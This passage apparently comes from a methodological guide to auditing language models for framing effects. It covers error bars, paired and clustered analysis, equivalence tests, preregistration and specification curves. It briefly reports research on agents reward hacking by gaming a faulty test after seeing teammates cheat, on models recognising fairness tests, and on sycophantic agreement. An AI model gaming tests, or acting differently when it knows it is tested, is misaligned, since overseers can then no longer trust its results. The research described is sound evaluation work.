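$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{mK}.$$

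The first term comes from the choice of items, and more calls do not reduce it. The second comes from the randomness of the model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this kind of formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two forms.

Take $\tau = 0.20$ and the same probabilities as before, 50% and 60%. With an average effect of 10 points and a bell-shaped spread, about three items in ten would actually shift the other way. Here are three ways to spend 1,000 calls per form:

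| Items × calls per form | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 5.0 points | 14 points | 52% |
| 200 × 5 | 2.6 points | 7 points | 97% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 2.3 points | 6 points | 99% |

Increasing the number of items from 20 to 200 halves the minimum detectable effect with the same total number of calls. With 20 items, even unlimited calls would only reduce the minimum to 12.5 points. For the same reason, Huang's 1.35 million calls on 18 dilemmas would give a minimum detectable effect of about 13 points if $\tau$ were 0.20.

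These figures are approximate because they assume the same two probabilities on every item. A real set includes items on which the model nearly always gives the same answer, and those add less noise. The multiplier of 2.80 is also slightly too small when the auditor estimates the spread from a few items. For 20 items it should be about 2.95, which raises the 14 points to nearly 15.

The auditor can estimate $\tau$ from a pilot, but the standard deviation of the observed differences overestimates it because it includes chance variation. With five calls per form, chance alone gives the differences a standard deviation of about 31 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed differences will have a standard deviation of about 37. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance ($0.138 - 0.098 = 0.040$) and taking the square root recovers the true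 value of 0.20, or 20 points.

Five calls per form may still be too few, because good items cost money. Each pair has to pass the equivalence checks, and some will fail. If preparing an item costs $C$ and a call costs $c$, the most precise audit for a given budget uses

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]\,C}{2c\,\tau^2}}$$

calls per form. At $2 per item and one cent per call, that is 35. If new items were free, the best choice would be one call per form and as many items as possible.

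More calls also help when the wording has a similar effect on every item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two typical models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Random variation in answers can also be the larger source of noise in a framing audit. With $\tau = 0.05$, the smallest effects that the 20-item and 200-item designs can detect are 6.9 and 6.3 points, so the two designs are about equally sensitive.

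An auditor needs the $\tau^2/K$ term only to generalise beyond the questions tested, for example to claim that a model "is sensitive to framing". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A company whose chatbot will always ask the same 20 screening questions can drop the term, and it can then detect an average effect of about 6 points with its 1,000 calls per form.

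### What counts as one observation

The *unit of analysis* is whatever the statistics treat as one independent observation. In the 20-item audit, an analyst who treats each call as a unit makes a mistake called *pseudoreplication* and will report a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 5.0. If the wording pushes individual items up or down but has no effect on average, this analyst will report a significant average effect 38% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

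The remedy is to reduce each item to one number, the difference $d_j$ between its rates on the two forms, and to calculate the standard error from those $K$ numbers:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (d_j - \bar d)^2}{K(K-1)}}.$$

This is a *paired analysis*, because it compares each item with itself. A model may approve of nearly every action in one dilemma and almost none in another, but those differences between dilemmas cancel out in $d_j$. An analyst who calculates a separate standard error for each form and then combines them keeps that variation. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance when two equally variable sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no sampling noise. (The paper's worked example gives a reduction of a third because of an arithmetic error.) Scores on two wordings of the same item should often correlate more strongly than that, which would make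 the gain larger.

Items can also be related to one another, like several versions of one story or one question in ten languages. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{j \in c}(d_j - \bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the groups. If the items in a group all lean the same way, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If they vary independently, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary formula. Miller applied clustering to the scores of Anthropic's models on two tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of several hundred passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

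A rule of thumb from survey sampling, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, estimates in advance how much correlation between items reduces the effective sample size. If each group has $n$ items and their results correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is $1 + \rho(n-1)$ times what it would be with independent items. For 40 dilemmas in five versions each, with a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 3.4, so the 200 items give about as much information as 59 independent ones.

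Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and warns that with only 11 to 20, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. This affects claims about language models in general, because each model counts as one group and most studies test fewer than 20. For such cases, Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends using bias-corrected methods or checking how much the result depends on the choice of method.

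Some errors affect every item at once. If an auditor writes 200 items but puts all of them into one template, such as "Would it be right to…?", any bias from that template stays in the average, no matter how many items there are. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as items are added, because they keep narrowing around an estimate that the shared error has shifted. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

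Suppose the framing effect in the 200-item design varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a single template, the minimum detectable effect for a claim about the frame in general is about 16 points, rather than the 7 in the table. Spreading the items over five templates lowers it to about 10.

The largest source of error differs from audit to audit, so Messing recommends a pilot that varies everything at once. In the safety application, where models judged whether replies were harmful, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

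### Many comparisons

An audit of three topics, four groups of people and three question formats makes 36 comparisons. If none of the effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or 84%. Extra comparisons cost almost nothing with a model, so auditors are more tempted than they would be with human respondents to keep trying prompts until one gives a significant result.

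The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0014, and keeping 80% power takes about twice as many items. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05 \times i/36$. It then counts the largest one that passes, and every smaller one, as significant. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results an auditor reports, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting even one. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, clustering and these corrections together.

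### Temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of sampling noise, unless the auditor wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, repeated calls can bring the variance per question down from 1/4 to 1/12. At temperature zero, every question scores exactly 0 or 1, so the variance is 1/4. All of it comes from differences between questions, so repeating the calls can't lower it, and only adding questions will make the average score more precise. Temperature zero can also change the average itself. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model is right 67% of the time at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

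If a model answers in one word and the provider releases the probabilities of the possible answers, the auditor can remove sampling noise by reading those probabilities, without changing the model's behaviour. Otherwise, the auditor can average the answers from several calls.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because of the rounding differences mentioned earlier. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with more digits nearly eliminated these differences, but only whoever runs the model can make that change. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that variation persists at temperature zero and recommends several trials per item and a power analysis to set the number of items. It mainly covers tests of capability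 and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, which include framing audits.

### When an audit finds nothing

A result that is not significant may mean that the effect is tiny or that the audit was too small to detect it. An *equivalence test* can distinguish these cases. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would not matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin, the auditor can conclude, at the 5% level, that the true effect is smaller than the margin.

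Ruling out an average effect takes slightly more data than detecting one of the same size. With $\tau = 0.20$ and five calls per form, an audit needs about 480 items for an 80% chance of ruling out an average effect of 5 points, assuming the true average is zero. The test concerns only the average, so the auditor should also report $\tau$.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how much work it takes to get an informative null result. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If question format can reverse a model's apparent bias, the conclusions of many discrimination audits are in doubt. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

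One study took 12 applications in each of three fields and gave them names suggesting different races and genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests in total. None of its 36 planned contrasts (three fields, four demographic groups and three formats) was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

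The planned main test was whether the Black–White difference in hiring changed between ratings and rankings. The change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one. Because this test would have been weak evidence on its own, Vohra and Ravikiran ran equivalence tests, using the effects from the charity study as margins.

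| Black–White difference in hiring | Estimate | Margin | 90% interval rules out effects above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Rank among four, larger sample | +0.008 positions | 0.067 | 0.052 |

Both intervals lie within their margins, the first only just. But a small advantage in ratings, about half the published size, is quite likely real. The 95% interval for hiring runs from 0.002 to 0.092 points in favour of Black applicants, and the one for lending from 0.016 to 0.074. The lending interval implies a *p*-value between 0.002 and 0.003, which would be convincing for a single planned test but is above the 0.0014 threshold for the smallest of 36 *p*-values.

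The ranking result has other limits. Vohra and Ravikiran calculate that their original sample could detect only differences of 0.25 positions or more, nearly four times the margin. They disclose that they added 600 groups of applications to the first 150 after seeing the first estimate. The charity study found no ranking effect for Black applicants, so the margin comes from its penalty for Asian applicants, and the test doesn't rule out an Asian penalty in hiring. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the published size for anyone. The larger sample reuses the same 12 job applications, although leaving out any one barely changed the results.

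**Planted effects** are another check on a null result. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis would recover them:

| Planted disparity (positions) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, so the analysis isn't losing or reversing effects. But it reliably recovers only effects of 0.25 or more, and the disputed effect is 0.067. Because the disparity was added to the rankings, the test also can't show whether the models picked up race from the names. In a framing audit, the auditor could test more of the process by planting the effect in the prompts, for example by adding a mild recommendation to one form.

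Some null results contain no information at all. In part of the ranking test, the four applications were identical except for the names, and the instructions allowed ties. The models tied all four every time. That looks like perfect fairness until one sees what happened when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood:

| What differed among the four applications | All tied | Called a fairness test, from a list of options | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
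|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, without a contrast in race | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models called near-identical applications a tie whatever the small difference was, so this part of the test couldn't have revealed a racial preference. The models also recognised it as a test, and the design can't show whether they chose ties for that reason or because the applications were so similar. In the last two rows, the models picked "fairness" slightly more often when there was no racial contrast to find, which shows how much a list of options inflates test recognition.

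Vohra and Ravikiran argue that the format of an audit affects its verdict more than demographics do. Their main evidence is that the first application in a list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The position effect is probably real (its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.18 positions) and is a good reason to balance the order of applications. But the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more.

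An apparent wording effect in the same study came from a mistake in the design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction, one version seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations below White ones, a far larger gap than any other contrast in the study. But the schedule for this smaller test had paired names with applications unevenly. Under the original wording, the applications given Black names in this test had averaged 2.96 points, and those given White names 3.39. Comparing the same applications reduced the estimated effect of the wording on the racial gap from −0.32 to −0.01. A new run that gave every application an equal share of names also showed no effect.

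More calls would only have made the −0.32 look more certain. Comparing the two groups' scores under the original wording, where they should have been equal, revealed the problem. A framing audit that uses each form for only some of its items can run the same check.

Even a precise null result may hold only for the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and measured how often its answers to other questions became self-interested. With reasoning switched on, the change was 1.2 points relative to training on good advice alone, in an experiment that could have detected a change of about 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same model changed by 30 points.

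## Fixing the design in advance

An auditor who ran Kaplan's test with reasoning on and off, then published only one of the results, could report either almost no change or a drastic one without publishing a false number. Auditors of language models face many such choices. *Preregistration* limits their freedom to choose after seeing the results by having them publish a dated commitment to the hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting any data.

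### How a search produces a result

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that behavioural experiments on models lack two restraints found in other research. Survey researchers also have many choices, but they must pay for another sample of people to test each new wording. Tests of what a model can do are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are usually fixed. Running another version of a behavioural experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and thousands of versions are defensible.

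Suppose an auditor tests ten wordings separately. If the framing has no effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. If the effect is real and each test has 80% power, the chance that at least one test misses it is 89%. In this example, the auditor could hide a real effect more easily than invent a false one. The true effect also varies between wordings, which makes it even easier to find a wording that gives the desired result.

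Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 versions to show what results a researcher could find by searching through designs. The experiment measured *anchoring*, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull later estimates toward it. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the scale used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented this as a robustness check.

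Some of that range reflects real differences between models and questions, but the most extreme of the 2,430 estimates will be partly due to luck. Someone looking for a particular result can use a version that stands out by luck just as well as one that reflects a real difference. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring itself.

The same problem arises when researchers use models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. With the models and prompts tested in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a researcher could have found a false positive for 94.4% of the effects that didn't exist, and could have hidden 98.1% of the real ones.

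### What to fix before the first call

A preregistration for a framing audit should be complete enough for a stranger to run the audit from it. It should state the model's full version identifier, the dates of the calls, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the maximum reply length and the rule for retrying failed calls.

The registration must give the exact wording of every prompt and any system message, the order of the options, and whether the auditor sends each question in a separate call. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that generates such variations automatically, reports that one small Llama model chose the same option more than 20 times as often when that option was listed last instead of first. If another model will grade the replies, the auditor should register that model's version and instructions too.

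Auditors rarely write a good prompt on the first try, so Vaccaro's template also covers the *pilot history*, which is how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. An auditor who tries fifteen prompts and keeps the one with the largest effect may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen.

A framing experiment from November 2026 shows why the design should be fixed before data collection. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had models choose between a sure option and a gamble, described as gains or as losses. Before choosing, the models could read up to four cards with more information. The written plan counted a gap between the two wordings as small if its whole 95% interval lay within 10 points of zero. But the researchers wrote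 the plan after 360 calls and, as they disclose, kept those calls in the analysis. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 met the standard in only one condition, and half of that condition's 240 calls predate the plan.

The auditor needs to fix the list of items, or the rule for drawing them, in advance so that they can't later drop items that spoil the result.

The number of refusals and unreadable answers can differ between forms. In Wang and Zhang's vote on survival, 98 of 1,640 answers to the "you" form were unusable, compared with 166 of 1,640 to the "everyone" form. Wang and Zhang kept these answers in the total, which gave the 64.5-point gap, and excluding them widens it to 72.0 points. Both methods are defensible, but in an audit with a smaller effect, a 7.5-point shift could change the verdict.

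The *primary contrast* is the one comparison that will decide the main claim. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests whether models abandon correct answers to questions in African languages. It uses four kinds of follow-up message, which gives six possible pairs to compare. Before generating any answers, it chose as its primary contrast the comparison between a message that presents a wrong answer as correct and one that attributes the wrong answer to an earlier reply and asks the model to check.

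This choice can matter a lot, as it did in Chandramouli and Gernand's study. Their plan pooled all versions of the scenarios, which gave some scenarios three times the weight of others. They later switched to a main comparison that gave each topic equal weight in each frame. With access to cards, the gap met the 10-point standard in 6 of 18 combinations of model and card limit under the planned comparison, but in only 2 under the new one. The new comparison is arguably better, and readers can judge the change because Chandramouli and Gernand reported both.

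A *stopping rule* says when data collection ends. If there is no real effect, an auditor who tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will still find one about 19% of the time, instead of 5%.

Finally, the auditor should state the *smallest effect of interest*, which serves as the margin for an equivalence test. In Chandramouli and Gernand's main comparison, two of the 24 gaps counted as small with their margin of 10 points. None would have with a margin of 5, and six would have with a margin of 15.

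### A registration for "forbid" and "allow"

Repeating Rugg's experiment on a model involves a trap. Rugg's gap is the share of "no" answers to *allow* minus the share of "yes" answers to *forbid*. A model that simply favours the word "no" will answer "no" to both and show Rugg's gap without reacting to the verbs at all. The audit therefore needs a control pair with the same structure, such as "Should this be legal?" and "Should this be illegal?" The primary contrast is the difference between the two gaps,

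$$D = \Delta_{\text{allow/forbid}} - \Delta_{\text{legal/illegal}},$$

in which a lean toward "no" cancels if it is equally strong on both pairs. A short registration could look like this:

| Field | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | The verbs change how often the model gives the restrictive answer. A difference will not count as proof of inconsistent views. |
| Model and dates | One dated version, by its full identifier. All calls within seven days of registration. |
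| Items | 200 actions that a government could ban, such as advertising gambling on television, in an attached list. No question about speeches against democracy, which the model may recognise. |
| Forms | Allow, forbid, legal and illegal for every item, in one of five attached templates. Options "yes", "no" and "no opinion", with "yes" before "no" in half the calls. |
| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning off, no system message, a new conversation for each call, calls in random order. |
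| Pilot history | Eight templates tried on 40 other items. The five with the fewest unreadable answers kept. All pilot results attached. |
| Unusable answers | One retry. After that, refusals and unreadable answers stay in the total, as does "no opinion". If their combined rate differs by more than 5 points between any two forms, the verdict is "inconclusive". |
| Primary contrast | $D$, averaged over items, with a standard error from the 200 item values. |
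| Stopping rule | Ten calls per form on each item, 8,000 in all. No analysis before the last call. |
| Smallest effect of interest | 10 points. |
| Verdict | "Too small to matter" if the 90% interval for $D$ lies within ±10 points. Otherwise "effect" if the 95% interval excludes zero, and "inconclusive" if it doesn't. |

Suppose the true value of $D$ varies between items with a standard deviation of 25 points. With ten calls per form, chance variation in the answers can raise the standard deviation of the 200 measured values to about 40 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The design has about a 94% chance of detecting a true average effect of 10 points, and about the same chance of ruling out an effect that large when the true average is zero.

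An audit may still depart from its registered design. If the provider withdraws the model on the third day, for example, the auditor will have to report an incomplete run. Registration allows such changes as long as the auditor discloses and explains them.

### Seventeen registered experiments

Vaid (2026) preregistered all 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which studied whether AI agents who saw a teammate cheat would cheat too. Vaid gave the 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass.

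Before each experiment, Vaid set the sample size using simulations based on cheating rates from an earlier experiment. A written protocol fixed the primary outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result. A predicted range is worth including in framing audits, because it is much harder to satisfy than a prediction that two forms will merely differ. Vaid dated and explained every amendment to the protocol. Vaid treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory, because the decision to pool the experiments came after they had finished.

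This preregistered series produced an unexpected finding and followed it up, although some researchers worry that preregistration discourages such discoveries. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could have seen any teammate's work. The third experiment traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't read it.

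Registering one experiment at a time also let Vaid fix a poor measurement. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions flagged by the automatic detector were really cheating. After a revision, at least 99.4% were in each of the next six experiments.

The weak point is that readers can't yet compare the protocols with the results, because Vaid committed them to the project's own repository and will release them with the published article. A public registry would have allowed the comparison from the start.

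### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, because nobody can search them in advance. But a released model is always available, so an auditor can search first and register afterwards. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop the procedure on current models, then register it with a rule saying which future models qualify. The confirmatory test runs on the first qualifying model released after registration.

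To test the idea, the researchers chose two tasks with known correct results. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, before the public had chatbots that could have written them. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and said which day had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether the effect recurred on the next.

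| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| False effects among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

The last row helps interpret the 73%. In the food-diary task, combinations that produced a false effect on one model also produced one on the next model 27% of the time, barely above the 24% rate for all results. The search therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is the purpose of the protocol. In the peer-review task, the rates were 26% and 12%, so the search still gave some advantage.

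But about a quarter of the false effects carried over in both tasks, far more than a 5% error rate. The low thresholds explain much of this. With 100 pairs of diaries, 53% is well within chance, and only two of the 184 results reached the 59% that Thomas and colleagues give as the level for statistical significance. The experiment is good evidence that committing early removes much of the benefit of searching, but it doesn't show how often the protocol would block a false result in an ordinary significance test.

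Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed to do so on Grok. The figure of 6 of 7 is rough because it comes from a single step from one model to another. GPT-5.4 was also missing from the registration's list of pilot models, though starting from GPT-5.3 instead would have given 5 of 5.

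Waiting for a new model without committing to a procedure would not have been enough. Five combinations produced a false effect on Grok 4.20, including four that had not done so on GPT-5.4, and a researcher free to search again would have found them.

Someone who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next eligible model. The bigger problem for an auditor is that the result concerns a different model. A hospital that wants to know whether wording sways its current assistant can't use a result about a model that another company releases next month.

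Framing audits also differ in that an effect can be real in one model and absent from another, because it is a property of the model. The reviews were written by people, whichever model read them, so an effect that appeared with only some models had to be false. The protocol therefore suits claims about language models in general much better than claims about a particular one.

An auditor of a particular model can register the prompts and analysis before knowing the final items. Someone else could then write the items, or the auditor could draw them from a large bank using the following week's lottery numbers.

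### Reporting every defensible prompt

An auditor can publish a *specification curve* instead of choosing one prompt. This means running every defensible combination of prompt, settings and analysis, then reporting all the estimated effects, sorted from lowest to highest. Vaccaro's 2,430 results form such a curve.

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to models playing Democratic and Republican survey respondents. Across 600 specifications, the gap between the parties was in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases on three questions. The curve also showed how much each choice mattered, which a single preregistered prompt could not have done. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variation in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

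The percentages depend on which specifications the researcher includes. If six of ten prompts show an effect, adding 20 near-copies of one that doesn't will lower the share from 60% to 20%. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that researchers who compare prompts usually choose a limited and arbitrary set based on their own intuitions. Thomas and colleagues object that specification curves don't prevent manipulation, since the researcher can choose which checks to run and report.

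Vaccaro proposes preregistering the curve, including the full set of prompts and models and the rule for combining the results. In the forbid/allow audit, the auditor could register all five templates at two temperatures, with "no opinion" counted both ways, and report all 20 estimates.

AI agents can now build much larger curves. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents working from competing research perspectives produced 4,392 analyses of a single question about immigration and welfare that all passed a methodological review. The software logged every analysis the agents tried, including those they left out of their final reports. An auditor who used agents in the same way could publish the log as a complete pilot history.

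### Can a registered test still be a bad one?

A registered audit that used the "amnesty" and "path to citizenship" questions would still count people with consistent views as contradicting themselves. A planned test can also be too imprecise to answer its question, as in the hiring audit. Under *Registered Reports*, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the study before the researchers collect data, so reviewers can catch a bad pair of questions while the auditor can still replace it.

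The philosopher Mariusz Maziarz objects more generally, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, that results depend on small design choices and that journals reward findings that contradict earlier ones. Researchers can therefore register whichever design seems likely to give a new result, which Maziarz calls *pre-hacking*. Even if every team follows its plan honestly, the field will still fill up with conflicting studies.

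In framing audits, two auditors could easily register different wordings and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Such a conflict is easier to resolve than one in psychology or medicine, because anyone with both sets of prompts can run them on the same model within hours, at least until the provider withdraws it.

Some economists doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when replication is cheap. Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in it for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published prompt only confirms the result for that prompt and reveals nothing about the prompts the researcher discarded. Critics can try other prompts just as cheaply, but someone has to take the time.

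Researchers also don't always keep to their plans. Maziarz cites a 2023 review which found that researchers left at least one planned hypothesis unreported in about half of preregistered psychology experiments. A dishonest auditor could search for an effect first and register the plan later, or register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the OSF registry makes every plan public after a delay. Neither registry can detect calls made to a model before registration. The main advantage of testing on an unreleased model is that it rules out such calls.

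Other critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. According to Maziarz's survey of the debate, Aba Szollosi and colleagues hold that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains it, not on the correct use of statistical tests. Daniël Lakens replies that a registration lets other people judge whether the test could have proved the prediction wrong. These positions are compatible, since an auditor will learn little from a registered test of "forbid" without some idea of why the word should matter, but even with a good theory may be tempted to keep trying prompts until one produces the predicted result.

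The evidence that preregistration works is encouraging but mixed. Vaccaro cites studies showing that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results, as it should if preregistration limits researchers' flexibility. However, researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Maziarz quotes Lakens as saying that it is too early to test preregistration adequately while so many registrations are vague or incomplete.

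## What differing answers show about what a model has learned

A well-run audit can establish that a model answers differently when "forbid" replaces "allow", but there are several possible explanations. The model may have learned to treat the two verbs as different in meaning, or it may be reacting to something that has little to do with forbidding. These explanations predict different results in further experiments, so an auditor can often distinguish between them.

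### Six explanations and how to separate them

| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit tied to an answer word, letter or position | The effect follows the word, letter or position, whatever the topic | Cross the answer formats and compare with free text |
| Real difference of meaning, learned from text | The effect survives a change of format, and the model can say what the difference is | Offer options that spell out each possible meaning |
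| Inference about the asker | The effect shrinks when the model knows who is asking | Name the same asker on both forms |
| Failure to process negation | The model also gets negated questions of fact wrong | Use the same wording in questions with known answers |
| No settled stance | Answers change mostly on close calls, and the model often declines to choose if it can | Offer "equal" and "it depends" |
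| Agreement rewarded in post-training | Answers move toward any view the user signals, and more so after post-training | Vary the user's view around a fixed question, in the base and post-trained models |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Rewarded agreement concerns training, while the others describe what happens when the model answers. For example, a model could guess that the asker dislikes a policy and agree because human raters rewarded agreement during training.

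Questions with a right answer can rule out the more charitable explanations of framing effects. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tests framing on simple number comparisons, where the answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and finds that the wording pushes models toward particular errors. A user's wording may reveal their mood, but it doesn't change which number is larger, so a framing effect on these questions is a mistake. The same mistake may not explain framing effects on opinion questions.

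*Mind the Gap* (2026) looks for unsettled stances by adding the options "Equal" and "Depends" to moral dilemmas that normally force a choice. An auditor should count the two separately, because a model with a firm view may still choose "Depends" when the prompt leaves out relevant facts.

*SyPS* (2026) tests for rewarded agreement by keeping the question fixed and changing the social cues around it, such as emotional pressure or a request for validation. It also tests paraphrases of the cues. On one data set, asking for an independent judgment had an effect of −0.196 relative to a neutral prompt, and two paraphrases of that request averaged −0.182, so the model seems to respond to the cue's meaning rather than its exact wording.

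### One forbid/allow result from start to finish

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the registered forbid/allow audit finds a 24-point gap between "allow" and "forbid" and a 6-point gap between "legal" and "illegal". The difference $D$ is 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 24, so the verdict is "effect".

The auditor first checks whether answer habits explain $D$. $D$ cancels a lean toward "no" only if the lean is equally strong on both pairs, so the auditor has the model reply in its own words, and a judge records whether each reply favours a restriction. $D$ falls only to 16, so the answer words explain little of it.

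The auditor next tests whether the model handles negation badly, since "forbid" is a negative verb even though it contains no "not". The auditor asks about existing laws, for example whether French law allows, or forbids, smoking inside restaurants. The model is right 97% of the time with either verb, so it can handle both.

The auditor then begins every prompt with the same sentence, which says that a city clerk is collecting views for a report. $D$ is now 15. The model's guess about the asker's politics might explain about a point of the effect, but not most of it.

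The main remaining explanations are a difference in meaning and an unsettled stance. To distinguish them, the auditor replaces "yes" and "no" on all four forms with four options: ban the activity, leave it legal without approving of it, officially approve it, or "I can't decide". $D$ drops to 3, but this is weak evidence for a difference in meaning, because clear options would probably make an undecided model more consistent too. The model's choices are stronger evidence. On the items where it had opposed both allowing and forbidding the activity, it now picks "leave it legal without approving" 70% of the time and "I can't decide" 10% of the time. Most of its apparent contradictions therefore came from a coherent middle position that "yes" and "no" couldn't express.

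To test for rewarded agreement, the auditor needs the base model. If $D$ is about as large there, post-training didn't create it. Developers of commercial models rarely release the base version, so the auditor may be able to report only that the model treats refusing to allow something as milder than forbidding it, without knowing why.

### Where in training an effect comes from

An 18-point effect in a finished model could come entirely from the base model or entirely from post-training, or it could be what remains of a 40-point effect that post-training reduced. Researchers can't distinguish these histories by querying the finished model alone, so they have to compare stages of training, or change the training and see how the effect changes.

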